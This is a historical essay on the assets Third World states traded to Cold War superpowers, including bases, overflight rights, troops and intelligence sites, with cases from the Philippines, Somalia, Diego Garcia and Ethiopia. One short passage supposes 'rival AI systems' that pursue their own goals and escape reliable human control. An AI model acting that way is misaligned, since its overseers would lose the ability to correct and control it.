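# What made Third World states valuable to Cold War patrons

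## Patrons, clients and what was traded

During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1945 to 1991, both superpowers gave poorer countries money, weapons, expert help and promises of protection in exchange for services. They received military bases, overflight rights, troops, votes at the United Nations, raw materials, sites for listening to the other side's radio traffic and, less tangibly, the sight of another government adopting their system. A patron is a great power that gives a weaker state money, arms or protection and expects services in return. A client is the weaker state, which is formally independent and can withhold its services or change patrons, at some loss to itself.

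An empire could in practice use its colonies' harbours as it wished. After a colony became independent, a foreign navy needed the new government's permission to use its harbours, and the government could ask for something in return.

### New states

In *Decolonization*, Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) use the word for two linked events. Several intercontinental empires dissolved into nation-states between about 1945 and 1975, and rule by people the population regards as alien lost its legitimacy, probably for good. Fraser (2013), in *Decolonization and the Cold War*, traces much of the early momentum to Japan, whose victories over European and American forces in the Second World War discredited colonial rule across Asia. The United States acknowledged Philippine independence in 1946, the Dutch accepted Indonesia's in 1949 after failing to reconquer it, and the French left Vietnam only after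 losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Africa followed, and in 1960 alone the United Nations, which had 51 founding members in 1945, admitted 17 states, 16 of them African. Most of the new governments had armies to equip and development plans that their own taxes could not pay for.

The name "Third World" dates from the same years. Odd Arne Westad's *The Global Cold War* traces its first use to French in the early 1950s. The term echoed the *tiers état*, the "third estate" of commoners before the French Revolution, and suggested both a downtrodden majority on its way up and a refusal to take orders from either superpower. During the Cold War it came to mean the mostly poor, often newly independent states of Asia, Africa and Latin America outside the two main blocs.

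### Why the superpowers came

At first the Cold War was mainly a contest over Europe. The communist victory in China in 1949 and the Korean War, which began in 1950, spread it to Asia. The Soviet Union took a serious interest in the rest of the Third World only after Stalin's death in 1953. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) follows historians in dating the worldwide contest for these countries from about 1955 to 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began to withdraw the Soviet Union from it.

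Scholars disagree about what the superpowers wanted. Meyer and Wesseler stress security. Each side feared that a country that joined the other could later become a mortal threat, and in the meantime each wanted political support, bases and strategic raw materials. Westad puts ideology first. Washington and Moscow each believed it had found the path to a modern society, and each needed other countries to follow its path to prove that it worked everywhere. In Westad's view, they wanted "control and improvement" more than plunder, which helps to explain why they spent so much on places with little to sell.

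Ideology is a poor guide to which governments the two superpowers supported. The Soviet Union supported Saddam Hussein while he persecuted Iraq's communists, and the United States under Ronald Reagan supported the communist leadership of Mozambique. Ideology probably does explain why the United States and the Soviet Union competed in such distant places at all.

Two crises in 1956 show the limits of the trade. Hungary, a member of the Soviet bloc, defied Moscow, and Soviet forces invaded and installed a loyal government. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The United States used its economic weight and its influence at the United Nations to make these allies withdraw. Fraser argues that President Eisenhower was willing to humiliate them to limit Soviet influence outside Europe. The Soviet Union had offered Egypt arms, as well as money for a dam on the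 Nile at Aswan. Hungary had little to bargain with because it could not leave its bloc, while both superpowers courted Egypt, which belonged to neither bloc.

### Non-alignment

Some Third World governments made a policy of joining neither bloc. In April 1955 leaders from 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung in Indonesia. They invited communist China and Japan but not the United States, the Soviet Union or the Western colonial powers. Many accounts date the Non-Aligned Movement to a meeting the next year between Yugoslavia's Tito, Egypt's Nasser and India's Nehru on the Adriatic island of Brioni. The history *Non-Alignment, 1946–1965* treats that date as a myth, because Nehru thought of Brioni as a "friendly call" and spent the next four years opposing the larger conference that Tito and Nasser wanted. That conference met in Belgrade from 1 to 6 September 1961, with 25 countries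 attending according to NAM Azerbaijan's *History of NAM*, the movement's own account.

Non-aligned states could take an active part in world politics and deal with the superpowers. Tito and Nehru had already declared in 1954 that theirs was "a positive, active and constructive policy", which they distinguished from neutrality. The 1961 membership rules, set out in NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, barred states that had joined a multilateral alliance made in the context of great-power conflicts. But a member could have a bilateral military agreement with a great power, or host its bases, as long as the two governments had not made the deal in the context of such a conflict. This test was easy to meet, since each government could describe its own motives. Cuba took part at Belgrade, and *Superclients and Superpowers* (Ronfeldt, 1978) later described it as a "superclient" of the Soviet Union.

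The movement was also slow to become an organization. Dinkel, in *The Non-Aligned Movement and the North-South Conflict*, argues that it took institutional form only in the 1970s, and that its heyday came in disputes between rich and poor countries more than in the contest between East and West. The movement gave its members a common platform and, in Fraser's account, room to manipulate the superpowers' rivalry. It did not set common terms for what they had to offer, and governments mostly made their own deals.

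### Aid for services

Jomo Kenyatta, then prime minister of Kenya, said in 1963, "We want to befriend all, and we want aid from everyone." Egypt came close to doing this. Nasser went back and forth between Western and Soviet offers for the Aswan dam until the Soviet Union paid for it. The United States then helped pay to move the ancient temples at Abu Simbel, which the dam's reservoir would have flooded.

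The sums were large for those who received them. Meyer and Wesseler combined American government records with declassified CIA reports on about 4,000 communist aid projects, and counted loans, grants and weapons together. The average recipient was promised aid worth more than 2% of its GDP and over a tenth of its government's budget. The money was concentrated, so the median recipient was promised about half the average, while the largest was promised more than 7% of GDP. Over the three decades the United States committed $426 billion to non-aligned countries and the Soviet Union $337 billion, in 2011 dollars. These figures are promises, and some of the money may have arrived late or never.

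Of the 113 countries that received aid from either superpower, 72 received it from both. Some, like Egypt, played the two off against each other. Others changed patrons and so received aid from each in turn.

The possibility of such a change gave clients leverage, the power to get concessions by threatening to withhold something the patron wanted. How much leverage they had is debatable. *Client States* (2010), a post on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that changing sides was expensive. Generals did not want to swap Western weapons for Soviet ones every few years, and merchants who had grown rich trading with one bloc stood to lose that trade. Patrons should therefore have called their clients' bluff more often. Yet policymakers on both sides seem to have taken the threat seriously and kept paying. They had some reason to, since Egypt, Ethiopia and Somalia did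 change sides.

Patrons could make threats too. After a left-wing coup in Peru in 1968, the new president, Juan Velasco Alvarado, moved to expropriate an American-owned oil company. The US government, afraid of an "Andean Cuba", threatened to stop trade in Peruvian sugar, and the two governments reached a compromise over the company. A client that sold most of its exports to its patron had much less room to bargain than its formal independence implied.

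Patrons got less general goodwill in return than they had hoped. Devpolicy's blog post *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) draws on the historian Robert Rakove to describe how Presidents Kennedy and Johnson failed to buy influence in the new states with aid, and how Washington had lost faith in the idea by the mid-1960s. Yet both superpowers went on paying for another twenty years, which suggests that they often wanted something more specific. In the two cases Ronfeldt compares, Cuba and the Soviet Union and Iran and the United States, the "major payoff" for everything else the patron did for the client was military facilities that extended the patron's own reach.

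An asset here is anything a patron wanted that a client could grant or refuse. Some assets were physical, such as bases, airspace, minerals and good antenna sites. Others were actions, such as providing soldiers who would fight, casting a vote at the United Nations, or serving as an example of the patron's system. Several also showed a client's geopolitical alignment, meaning how far it sided with one great power over the other.

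### Four questions about any asset

What a client could charge for an asset depended mostly on the answers to four questions. The examples are invented.

1. Did the patron need it? A patron planning for war in the northern seas has little use for a harbour in the far south, however deep the water.

2. Was there an alternative, meaning another place, supplier or technology that would give the patron the same service without this client? If three neighbouring islands each have a runway long enough for the same bombers, none of them can charge much.

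3. Could the patron take it without the client's consent? A great power can occupy an empty reef over a weekend, but it will get little copper out of a mine if the miners stay at home.

4. Was a rival bidding for it, or was it worth denying to one? A patron with forty airfields in a region may rent a forty-first and leave it empty, so that the rival's aircraft cannot land there.

The last example involves denial value, the value to a patron of keeping an asset from its rival even if the patron had no use for the asset itself. Denial value could make something valuable when nobody needed it, which explains much of the superpowers' competition over countries that had neither good harbours nor rare minerals. But it protected a client less well than need did. A patron that needs a runway has to keep it in working order and its host reasonably content, while a patron that only wants to keep its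 rival off the runway can achieve that even if the runway is wrecked.

Consent was a matter of degree, because a patron could often get its way without invading, for example by threatening a client's trade or supporting a friendlier faction. The deciding factor was whether taking an asset cost more than paying for it, which varied between assets, even within the same country.

### Two meanings of "AI bloc"

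The rivalry between the United States and China has brought these questions back. Meyer and Wesseler use their Cold War estimates to work out how China would respond to the closure of the American aid agency USAID. Artificial intelligence is another reason to ask them. The states and companies that lead in building it need electricity, land, minerals, chips and customers, some of which are in countries with no leading AI industry, and people in those countries want to know what they can ask for in return. A more distant worry is what people anywhere would have left to offer if machines could do most of their work. The phrase "AI bloc" can refer to either situation, so two terms are needed. An AI power is a state or company, run by people, that leads in building AI and competes with others for inputs and customers. It forms one kind of bloc with its partners. Rival AI systems are advanced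 AI systems that pursue their own goals, compete with each other and escape reliable human control. A group of them would form another kind of bloc. AI powers exist now, and like the Cold War patrons they have to deal with other governments. Blocs of rival AI systems are hypothetical, and it is unclear whether they would want anything that people have, or would need anyone's consent to take it.

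## Bases, overflight rights and troops

Military bases came closer than any other asset to having a market price. Base agreements usually had an end date, and as it approached the host could ask for more. Some of the governments that bargained hardest, such as Spain, Turkey and Portugal, were American allies rather than Third World states, but they sold the United States the same service, and Third World governments could see what they got for it.

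### What a base did

The need to refuel aircraft and ships largely decided where bases had to be. A fighter of the 1960s could fly out a few hundred miles and still get home. An oil-fired destroyer steaming fast might need more fuel within a week, and every warship eventually needed a dry dock. A great power that expected to fight far from home had to keep fuel, ammunition, spare parts and mechanics near the likely battlefield, usually in another country.

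Bases served different purposes. Lajes, an airfield in Portugal's Azores islands in the Atlantic, was mainly used for refuelling. *U.S.–Portuguese Relations and Lajes Field Air Base* (Amaral, 2014) puts its fuel store at over 65 million gallons, the US Air Force's largest in Europe. The American Seventh Fleet repaired and resupplied its ships at Subic Bay in the Philippines, and would otherwise have had to send them to Japan, Guam or Hawaii. Other bases stored weapons in case of war, or were places where troops and aircraft gathered before an operation. The radar at Thule in northern Greenland gave early warning of Soviet missiles, which would have crossed the Arctic to reach North America.

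Navies also depend on foreign bases, according to *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh 2016), a RAND Corporation study of American access to such bases since 1945. Navies sometimes claim otherwise, since carriers bring their own runways and tankers can refuel ships at sea, but the patrol aircraft that protect a carrier from submarines fly from land, and a modern warship that has fired its missiles has to reload in a calm port.

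The range of aircraft and missiles determined where a patron needed bases, so a change in range could make a base worthless. In the early 1950s the main American nuclear bomber, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling, so the US Air Force built large airfields in Morocco. Within a decade it had longer-range bombers, more tanker aircraft and missiles that it could launch from Montana. When newly independent Morocco asked the Americans to leave, the United States agreed in 1959 to withdraw by the end of 1963.

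The Soviet Union had difficulty projecting force beyond its own neighbourhood. Thompson (1981), in *Comparative Power Projectional Capabilities*, a study under a US Navy contract, estimated that within 2,000 miles of Soviet or Soviet-controlled territory Moscow could deploy a superior force faster than Washington could. Thompson wrote at a time of great American alarm and counted nearly every left-wing coup as a Soviet gain. But this limit on Soviet reach explains why a single friendly port in Africa could cause such worry, since each one gave Soviet ships and aircraft a new place to start from.

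### Permission to land and fly over

A government controls its airspace as well as its land, so it can let a patron keep a base and still refuse to let aircraft use it for a particular war. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh therefore distinguish peacetime access, the standing right to be there, from contingency access, the permission to carry out a specific operation. When the United States bombed Libya in 1986, France and Spain would not let the bombers cross their airspace, so the crews flying from Britain had to go around the Iberian peninsula.

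In 1973 a whole operation depended on one such permission. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and the Soviet Union was soon flying weapons to both. President Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had planned to ration arms to Israel to keep some control over its strategy. According to *Anatomy of an airlift*, they gave up this plan because they needed to match the Soviet deliveries.

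The Americans first tried to hire civilian aircraft. The State Department's *Telegram 202479 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal* contains the first request, for 10 to 20 chartered flights a day to stop at Lajes for fuel and a change of crew. But American airlines turned the work down because they feared for their business with Arab countries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nickel Grass*. On 12 October Nixon decided to use the air force's own transports. Its standard long-range transport, the C-141, could not yet refuel in flight, so it had to land on the way. With the Arab states threatening an oil embargo, every ally except Portugal denied the aircraft landing and overflight rights.

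Portugal was reluctant too. In a memorandum that the State Department summarized in its reply, it said it feared that Arab states might cut off its oil, help the rebels in its African colonies or attack its citizens and aircraft. It asked what guarantees Washington could give, requested help with an arms embargo pending in Congress and raised the renewal of the Azores base agreement. Nixon answered the first signs of hesitation with a harsh letter, which Kissinger described in his memoirs as a threat to leave Portugal to its fate. The State Department noted that the foreign minister, Rui Patrício, was "visibly upset" and insisted that Portugal was not bargaining. The prime minister, Marcello Caetano, overruled him the same day. He wrote that he was relying on Nixon's word that his country "will not remain defenseless".

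The United States flew 12,000 tons of equipment to Israel. Portugal got little for its help. In the *Letter From Portuguese Prime Minister Caetano to President Nixon*, which Washington received in November, Caetano complained that Congress was voting to embargo arms to Portugal even as the White House asked for its help. Arab oil exporters added Portugal to their embargo. The base agreement was due to expire in February 1974, and Pickering had predicted in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* that Lisbon would demand as much as it could get in return. In *National Security Study Memorandum 189*, Kissinger ordered a priority review of the negotiations. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew Caetano, and the new government gave up the African colonies that he had wanted American help to keep.

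Portugal had the only runway on offer when Washington most needed one, but it still got a poor deal. It was fighting three colonial wars with little foreign support, so a threat from Nixon carried weight. Caetano also had to answer at once but could get anything in return only later, when the Americans were no longer in a hurry. Meanwhile, the US Air Force began reducing its need for Lajes, and by 1982 it had equipped its C-141s to refuel in the air.

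### The Philippine bases

In March 1947 the newly independent Philippines let the United States, its former ruler, keep 23 installations on 99-year leases, with jurisdiction over the land and over offences involving American servicemen, according to Country Studies, a Library of Congress series. Brown and Dulay (2020), in *Barracks and barricades*, write that President Manuel Roxas agreed because he feared the Americans would otherwise leave altogether.

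Clark Air Base and Subic Bay were the most important American sites in the Philippines. Clark housed fighters, airlift and communications units and the main air-to-ground training for American air forces in the Pacific. A former Pentagon official told the oral history archive ADST that it had "the only real bombing range in the entire Pacific". Subic Bay had a naval station, an airfield, a supply depot and a ship repair yard. In 1966 the American and Philippine governments cut the remaining term of the leases to 25 years. The agreement could therefore end in September 1991, which gave every later Philippine government a date to bargain towards.

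Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines from 1965 to 1986, used the American bases as leverage. He dragged out the talks, publicized accidents at the bases, visited Beijing in 1975 and signed a non-aggression pact with communist Vietnam in 1978. American officials told ADST that his wife, Imelda, liked to play the superpowers off against each other, and that the couple would periodically threaten to lease the bases to the Soviets. The Americans called their payments economic assistance and the Filipinos called them rent. The distinction mattered because the United States could cut aid when it liked but would be obliged to pay rent.

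Marcos could also point to what other host countries received. Heritage Foundation's *The Key Role of U.S. Bases in the Philippines* lists American base deals of the 1970s worth $1.2 billion over five years to Spain, $1 billion over four years to Turkey and $700 million to Greece, when the Philippines was getting $50 million in grants. Cooley and Nexon (2013), in *The Empire Will Compensate You*, describe this as a general weakness in the American network. Washington prefers to bargain with each host separately, and loses some of the advantage of doing so when hosts learn one another's terms.

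The agreement Marcos reached in 1979 was the first on payments tied to the bases, according to Country Studies' *Political Economy of United States Military Bases*.

| Year | American commitment | Average per year | What Manila had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $500 million over five years | $100 million | More than once, Marcos changed his terms |
| 1983 | $900 million over five years | $180 million | No public figure |
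| 1988 | $962 million over two years | $481 million | $2.3–2.4 billion |
| 1991 | Ten more years at Subic only | $203 million at the start | $825 million a year, before the loss of Clark |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and until at least 1988 they were not firm commitments. President Carter pledged only his "best effort" to get the $500 million from Congress.

Brown and Dulay point out that in 1976 Marcos turned down an offer of about twice as much money as he accepted in 1979. In the meantime, the United States gave back 92% of the land at Clark and 60% at Subic, put a Filipino commander over each base and flew the Philippine flag there. Marcos told the legislature that the agreement completed "the liberation of the Philippines". Washington gave up less than it appeared to, since it kept the runways and the docks, but the concessions were useful to a ruler whose opponents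 spoke of a "US-Marcos Dictatorship".

The 1983 base talks took less than two months. By then the communist New People's Army was growing into a serious threat, and Marcos wanted American help more than a public quarrel. Corazon Aquino, who replaced him after a popular uprising in 1986, had once signed a statement calling for the bases to go. In office she kept them, as she faced the same insurgency and a series of attempted military coups. During the coup attempt of December 1989, American fighters flew over the rebel camps. One of her advisers told Brown and Dulay that he was "wrapping her in the American flag" to keep her safe from her own army. Tables of payments leave out this protection, which may have been worth more to Aquino than the cash.

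Corazon Aquino's government bargained over how much the United States would pay for its bases in the Philippines. Time's *How Much for The Bases?* reports that in 1988 Manila asked for $2.3 billion a year and Washington first offered $360 million. After seven months they settled on $481 million, with another $355 million in soft loans and guarantees. Critics in Manila thought this was too little.

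When the next talks began in 1990, Washington again offered about $360 million a year and Manila asked for $825 million, according to Green Left's *US pullout from Clark base secure Subic*. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash. Restoring it would have cost more than $500 million, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported, and the Americans decided to give it up. The Cato Institute noted that the Pentagon had called both bases essential almost to the end, then conceded under pressure that it could do without Clark. On 27 August the governments signed a treaty giving the United States ten more years at Subic.

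The Philippine constitution of 1987 required the Senate to approve any treaty allowing foreign bases. The treaty to extend the American stay at Subic Bay needed 16 of the 23 votes, but 12 senators voted against it on 16 September 1991. President Aquino proposed a referendum to overturn the result, then gave up the idea and offered the Americans three years to withdraw. The two governments failed to agree on a timetable, and the last American forces left Subic in November 1992.

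Brown and Dulay argue that the Senate refused because governments accept foreign bases when they fear being overthrown and resent them when they feel safe. By 1991 the communist insurgency had shrunk to about half its former strength. Aquino still feared coups, but the senators were not the targets and had more to gain from nationalism. Approval of the Senate rose by more than 35 points after the vote. Joseph Estrada, a film star turned senator who had campaigned against the bases, became vice president in 1992 and president in 1998.

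Alternatively, the senators may have rejected $203 million in the hope of a better offer and found that Washington no longer cared enough to make one. Brown and Dulay reply that Manila had always asked for too much, so greed cannot explain why the talks failed only in 1991. This is fair, but other things had changed besides the insurgency. The volcano had ruined one of the two bases, and the Soviet Union, whose navy had been using Cam Ranh Bay across the South China Sea, was collapsing. Because all this happened within two years, this one case cannot show which change mattered most.

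The closures hurt the people around the bases, which had provided an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 jobs in the 1980s. GAO (1992), the audit office of the US Congress, put the separation pay owed to Filipino employees at $71.3 million. It also reported heavy pollution at both sites. American officials thought that cleaning them up to American standards could cost as much as cleaning up the worst toxic sites in the United States, but the 1947 agreement did not oblige the United States to pay for any of it. The US Navy moved some of its logistics staff to Singapore and spread other work among its remaining bases in the Pacific.

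The Philippines' location became valuable again when China emerged as a new rival. In 1995 China occupied a reef that the Philippines claimed, and in 1998 Manila signed an agreement allowing American forces to visit. *The Politics of Foreign Military Bases* (Brown 2020), the dissertation from which the Philippine study grew, treats this as a return of great-power conflict. The episode also fits the dissertation's broader statistical finding that external threats do more than any other factor to make hosts accept foreign forces.

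### Berbera

Somalia's port of Berbera lies on the Gulf of Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a naval and air base there and armed and trained the Somali army in return. Neighboring Ethiopia had an American communications station and American fighter aircraft.

*Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden* (Wilkins, 2019) describes how Ethiopia and Somalia swapped patrons. Revolutionary officers overthrew Ethiopia's emperor in 1974 and began asking Moscow for arms. In July 1977 Somalia's president, Siad Barre, invaded the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region where many Somalis lived, against Soviet advice. Moscow hoped to keep both countries as clients, so it cut aid to Barre to make him negotiate. Instead, he expelled his Soviet advisers in November, expecting American weapons to follow. Somalia lost the war after the Soviet Union sent Ethiopia more than 100,000 tons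 of equipment over four months and 17,000 Cuban troops arrived to help use it.

The American weapons did not come in time because Washington would not arm Somalia after it had invaded Ethiopia. Barre had already expelled the Soviets, the only other power competing for Somalia's bases, so he had no leverage left. The Soviet Union lost a good port in Somalia but gained a much larger client in Ethiopia, along with an anchorage on Ethiopia's Red Sea islands. By 1983 it had supplied Ethiopia with over $2.3 billion in equipment.

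Two events in 1979 led the United States to look for ports and runways from which it could reach the Persian Gulf. The Iranian revolution deprived it of its main partner there, and in December Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. In August 1980 Barre agreed to let American forces use Berbera in exchange for about $40 million in military credits over two years. Kenya and Oman signed similar agreements the same year. With several hosts available and Moscow committed to Ethiopia, Washington had no reason to pay Barre anything like what the Soviets had spent.

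### Diego Garcia

In the late 1950s, US Navy planners expected decolonization and worried that new governments could raise the rent on bases or expel foreign forces, so they began to list small, sparsely populated islands that European powers still held. One was Diego Garcia, an atoll in the Chagos Archipelago in the middle of the Indian Ocean, which Britain governed as part of its colony of Mauritius.

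In 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from it and made the islands part of a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. Britain paid Mauritius £3 million. It also took three islands from the Seychelles, another British colony, and built the Seychelles an international airport in compensation. In 1966 it gave the United States the use of the territory for 50 years, rent-free. In return, the United States secretly waived up to $14 million that Britain owed on the Polaris missiles it was buying for its submarines, an arrangement that became public in the 1970s.

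Between 1,500 and 2,000 people lived on the islands, most of them descended from enslaved Africans and Indian labourers whom planters had brought to grow coconuts. British officials described them as temporary contract workers, because a settled population would have obliged Britain to report on the territory to the United Nations. At first the authorities stopped islanders who had travelled to Mauritius from coming home. Then they let supplies run down. By 1973 they had shipped everyone who remained to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many lived in great poverty. Britain paid £650,000 towards their resettlement, but the money took some years to reach them. It paid another £4 million in 1982.

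The Seychelles shows how a population with its own government could profit from a foreign base. The US Air Force had run a satellite tracking station on its main island, Mahé, since 1963. Bateman, a historian of American space policy, writes that the independence of British territories threatened American access to several such sites in the Indian Ocean. After independence in 1976, the Seychelles demanded costly concessions for the station. A coup the following year brought in a socialist president who courted Moscow but let the Americans stay and continued to charge them. The United States eventually built another station on Diego Garcia and closed the one on Mahé in 1996. The Seychelles had earned money from the station for two decades, but its demands had also given the United States a good reason to move to an island with no local government to bargain with.

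Diego Garcia, which began as a modest communications station, became more valuable over the same years. After the shocks of 1979 the Americans lengthened the runway and anchored ships full of military equipment in the lagoon, and bombers flew from the atoll against Iraq in 1991, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq again in 2003. None of this gave the islanders any bargaining power. They had no government of their own, and the base did not need their labour because it could bring in contract workers from the Philippines and elsewhere. Britain could remove them with very little consequence to itself, so neither Britain nor the United States had to offer them anything in return for their consent.

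Since then, the islanders and Mauritius have made their gains through courts and diplomacy. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and should give up the archipelago. In 2025 Britain agreed to do so in exchange for a 99-year lease of Diego Garcia, with annual payments to the government of Mauritius. The agreement does not allow the islanders to resettle on Diego Garcia. *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*, a July 2026 roundtable by Blankenship, Preble and colleagues, notes that the agreement still awaited ratification and that the Trump administration was drafting a proposal to buy the islands instead.

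### How often hosts refuse

Famous cases like these tend to be quarrels. Brown (2012), in *The Sound of Silence*, collected a fuller record of American talks about overseas base rights from 1939 to 1971, with 218 rounds of negotiation and 59 agreements. He mainly finds that a state's international power shapes whether its leaders admit they are negotiating, and how much that publicity affects their concessions and the chance of agreement. He thinks leaders usually worry more about what other states will see than about voters. From 1951 to 1953, for instance, Denmark negotiated openly and had to consider foreign reactions, while Norway negotiated in secret and could deny it. Marcos fits this only partly, because he staged his disputes for audiences at home as well as abroad.

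Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that host states approved 90% of formal US requests to use their territory for particular operations between 1945 and 2014. They note that the true rate of support was lower, because officials often do not ask when they expect a refusal. Hosts refused requests to support limited strikes more often than requests to support major wars, apparently because they were more afraid of retaliation. Having a large permanent US base did not make a host more likely to approve a request.

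Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also found that hosts motivated mainly by payment were the least reliable, both in peacetime and in a crisis, while countries whose elites valued the relationship for itself were the most reliable. Payment may not be what makes these hosts unreliable, since a government that sees little benefit in an American presence will want money for it. But hard bargaining can still weaken a host's position. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh advise Washington to avoid such hosts where it can and to ask several countries for access for every operation, which would reduce the leverage of each.

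### Long-range weapons and the Iran war

The United States still relies on foreign bases, although people have been predicting their end since the first intercontinental missiles. Even the June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites, in which seven B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back without landing, depended on tanker aircraft that refueled them along the way, and tankers need runways too. Brookings describes the American way of war as still resting on sea power and a network of allies that grant access, basing and overflight.

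The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the network much harder, and showed that having a base still did not guarantee permission to use it. Spain refused to let American forces use Rota and Morón, and 15 American planes left the south of the country (Rasheed and Al Hasan 2026, *America's Gulf Bases Are No Longer Shields*). Italy denied permission to use an air base in Sicily.

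Iran attacked the bases themselves. Within 48 hours it hit sites in Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while their governments insisted that nobody was using their territory for the war, according to MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026). The US military had moved many of its troops out beforehand, the Washington Examiner reports. Truthout, citing the New York Times, reports that officials thought many of the 13 American bases near Iran had become "all but uninhabitable". Gulf air defences worked well, and the Arab Gulf States Institute credits Emirati forces with stopping about 92% of the ballistic missiles fired at them. The rest still did a great deal of damage.

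Long-range weapons have made some bases less valuable, mostly because the enemy has them too. A headquarters in Qatar, about a hundred miles from Iran, is easy to hit. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Kenneth McKenzie, a retired American general who wants to move bases farther west, especially to Israel, because he expects Israel to impose the fewest restrictions. The United States would still need host countries, but different ones would matter.

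The war has also made hosting American bases riskier. Gulf rulers long regarded the bases as protection against Iraq and Iran, according to the Middle East Institute, but in 2026 Iran attacked Kuwait because of the bases there. Blankenship argues in the roundtable that hosts facing a serious threat, such as Poland and South Korea, will accept this risk, but that Washington should worry about losing bases in countries that need its protection less. Money can still persuade some hosts. Djibouti, across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, has both an American and a Chinese base. Wilkins reports that it raised the American rent by $25 million a year in 2014, and that China has lent it nearly $1 billion.

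### Troops

Clients could also supply soldiers. The United States wanted allies in Vietnam, partly for the fighting and partly to show that it was not alone, and it paid the Asian ones to come. South Korea sent the most, about 50,000 men at the peak. In 1966 Washington promised to re-equip its army, cover the cost of the deployment and buy Korean supplies for the war. South Korea earned roughly $1 billion from the war, and some of its largest companies began their overseas business there. About 5,000 of its soldiers died. Thailand sent troops on similar terms, and the Philippines sent around 2,000 engineers and medical staff. Australia and New Zealand paid for their own troops.

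South Korea could negotiate good terms because few other governments would send so many combat troops to Vietnam. It also hoped to keep American forces on its border with the communist North, but was less successful. In 1971, when Nixon was leaving Vietnam and needed Korean soldiers less, he withdrew about 20,000 American troops from South Korea over its government's objections.

Fidel Castro decided on his own to send the first Cuban combat units to Angola in November 1975, although Thompson's 1981 study treats Cuban troops in Africa as Soviet proxies. He wanted to save a left-wing movement from defeat by its rivals and a South African invasion. Moscow supplied weapons and later helped with transport. In Ethiopia, the Cubans and Soviets planned the campaign together. The Soviet Union was already supporting Cuba's economy with cheap oil and a high price for its sugar, so it did not pay separately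 for the soldiers. Moscow gained influence that it would have found risky to seek with its own army, and Castro gained standing in the Third World and a stronger claim on Soviet help.

Iran even paid for its own equipment. Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf in 1971, and Nixon, still fighting the Vietnam War, did not want to send American troops in their place. In 1972 he promised the Shah almost any non-nuclear weapon he wished to buy. The Shah spent billions of dollars of oil revenue on American arms and sent troops to help Oman's sultan defeat a left-wing rebellion. The United States got an ally to police the region at little expense, but had little control over him. The Shah pushed for higher oil prices, which hurt the United States, and Ronfeldt warned in 1978 that such "superclients" were becoming regional powers with objectives of their own. Because the arrangement depended on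 the Shah himself, the United States lost its ally, a large arms customer and its listening posts near the Soviet border when the revolution drove him out in 1979.

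## Listening posts and other intelligence access

A patron could often choose between several runways within range of a likely war, but it had far fewer options for listening posts. The American posts in Iran could detect Soviet missiles soon after they left their test range in Kazakhstan, and very few other friendly countries were close enough. Other sites were valuable because radio reception was good there, or because satellites passed overhead at the right time. Some of these sites belonged to poor governments, which the United States compensated largely with weapons.

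### Why spying needed particular ground

Engineers seldom recover a long-range test missile in one piece, so they fit it with instruments that measure such things as acceleration and fuel pressure. A radio sends these readings, called telemetry, to the ground during the flight. Satellites also send telemetry on their own condition. Each superpower tried to record the other's telemetry because an analyst who worked out which reading was which could estimate a new missile's range and the weight of the warhead it could carry.

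These signals travel in nearly straight lines, while the Earth's surface curves. An antenna at sea level 600 miles from a launch pad cannot pick up a missile's signals until the missile has climbed to about 45 miles. At 1,200 miles, the missile must climb to about 190 miles, and by then most of the engine burn is over and the analyst has missed the most useful part. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the height, so a country next to a test range could offer access to early-flight signals that a country two borders away could not.

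Ordinary long-distance radio used short waves, which bounce off the upper atmosphere, so a receiver could pick up stations thousands of miles away if it stood somewhere with little local interference. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given station in about ten minutes, so its owner needs several ground stations along its path to send it commands and collect its data.

### Kagnew Station

Asmara, the capital of Eritrea, stands on a plateau about 7,600 feet above the Red Sea. The US Army opened a radio station there in 1943, after Britain drove out the Italians, and later named it Kagnew Station. In 1952 the United Nations joined Eritrea to Ethiopia, so the Americans needed the consent of Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, to keep it.

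Ethiopia's foreign minister pointed out during the talks that his country had been trying to get weapons from the United States for more than six years, according to a State Department record. Washington was considering only a small amount of aid, and in 1952 the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Ethiopia* suggested a limit of about $5 million. The base talks sped up approval. On 8 May 1953 American diplomats asked for quick approval of arms aid "for maximum effect on the negotiation of our base rights agreement", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. President Eisenhower signed the approval four days later. By the end of the month Ethiopia had its arms agreement and the United States had the station for 25 years.

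In 1959 Haile Selassie visited Moscow and signed for a loan of 100 million roubles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the trip, the CIA's director told the National Security Council about the loan. The next year the United States secretly promised to equip and train an Ethiopian army of up to 40,000 men, and got permission to enlarge its listening post at Kagnew. The timing suggests that the Moscow trip helped Ethiopia get the promise. The American public learned of it only in 1970, from a Senate subcommittee.

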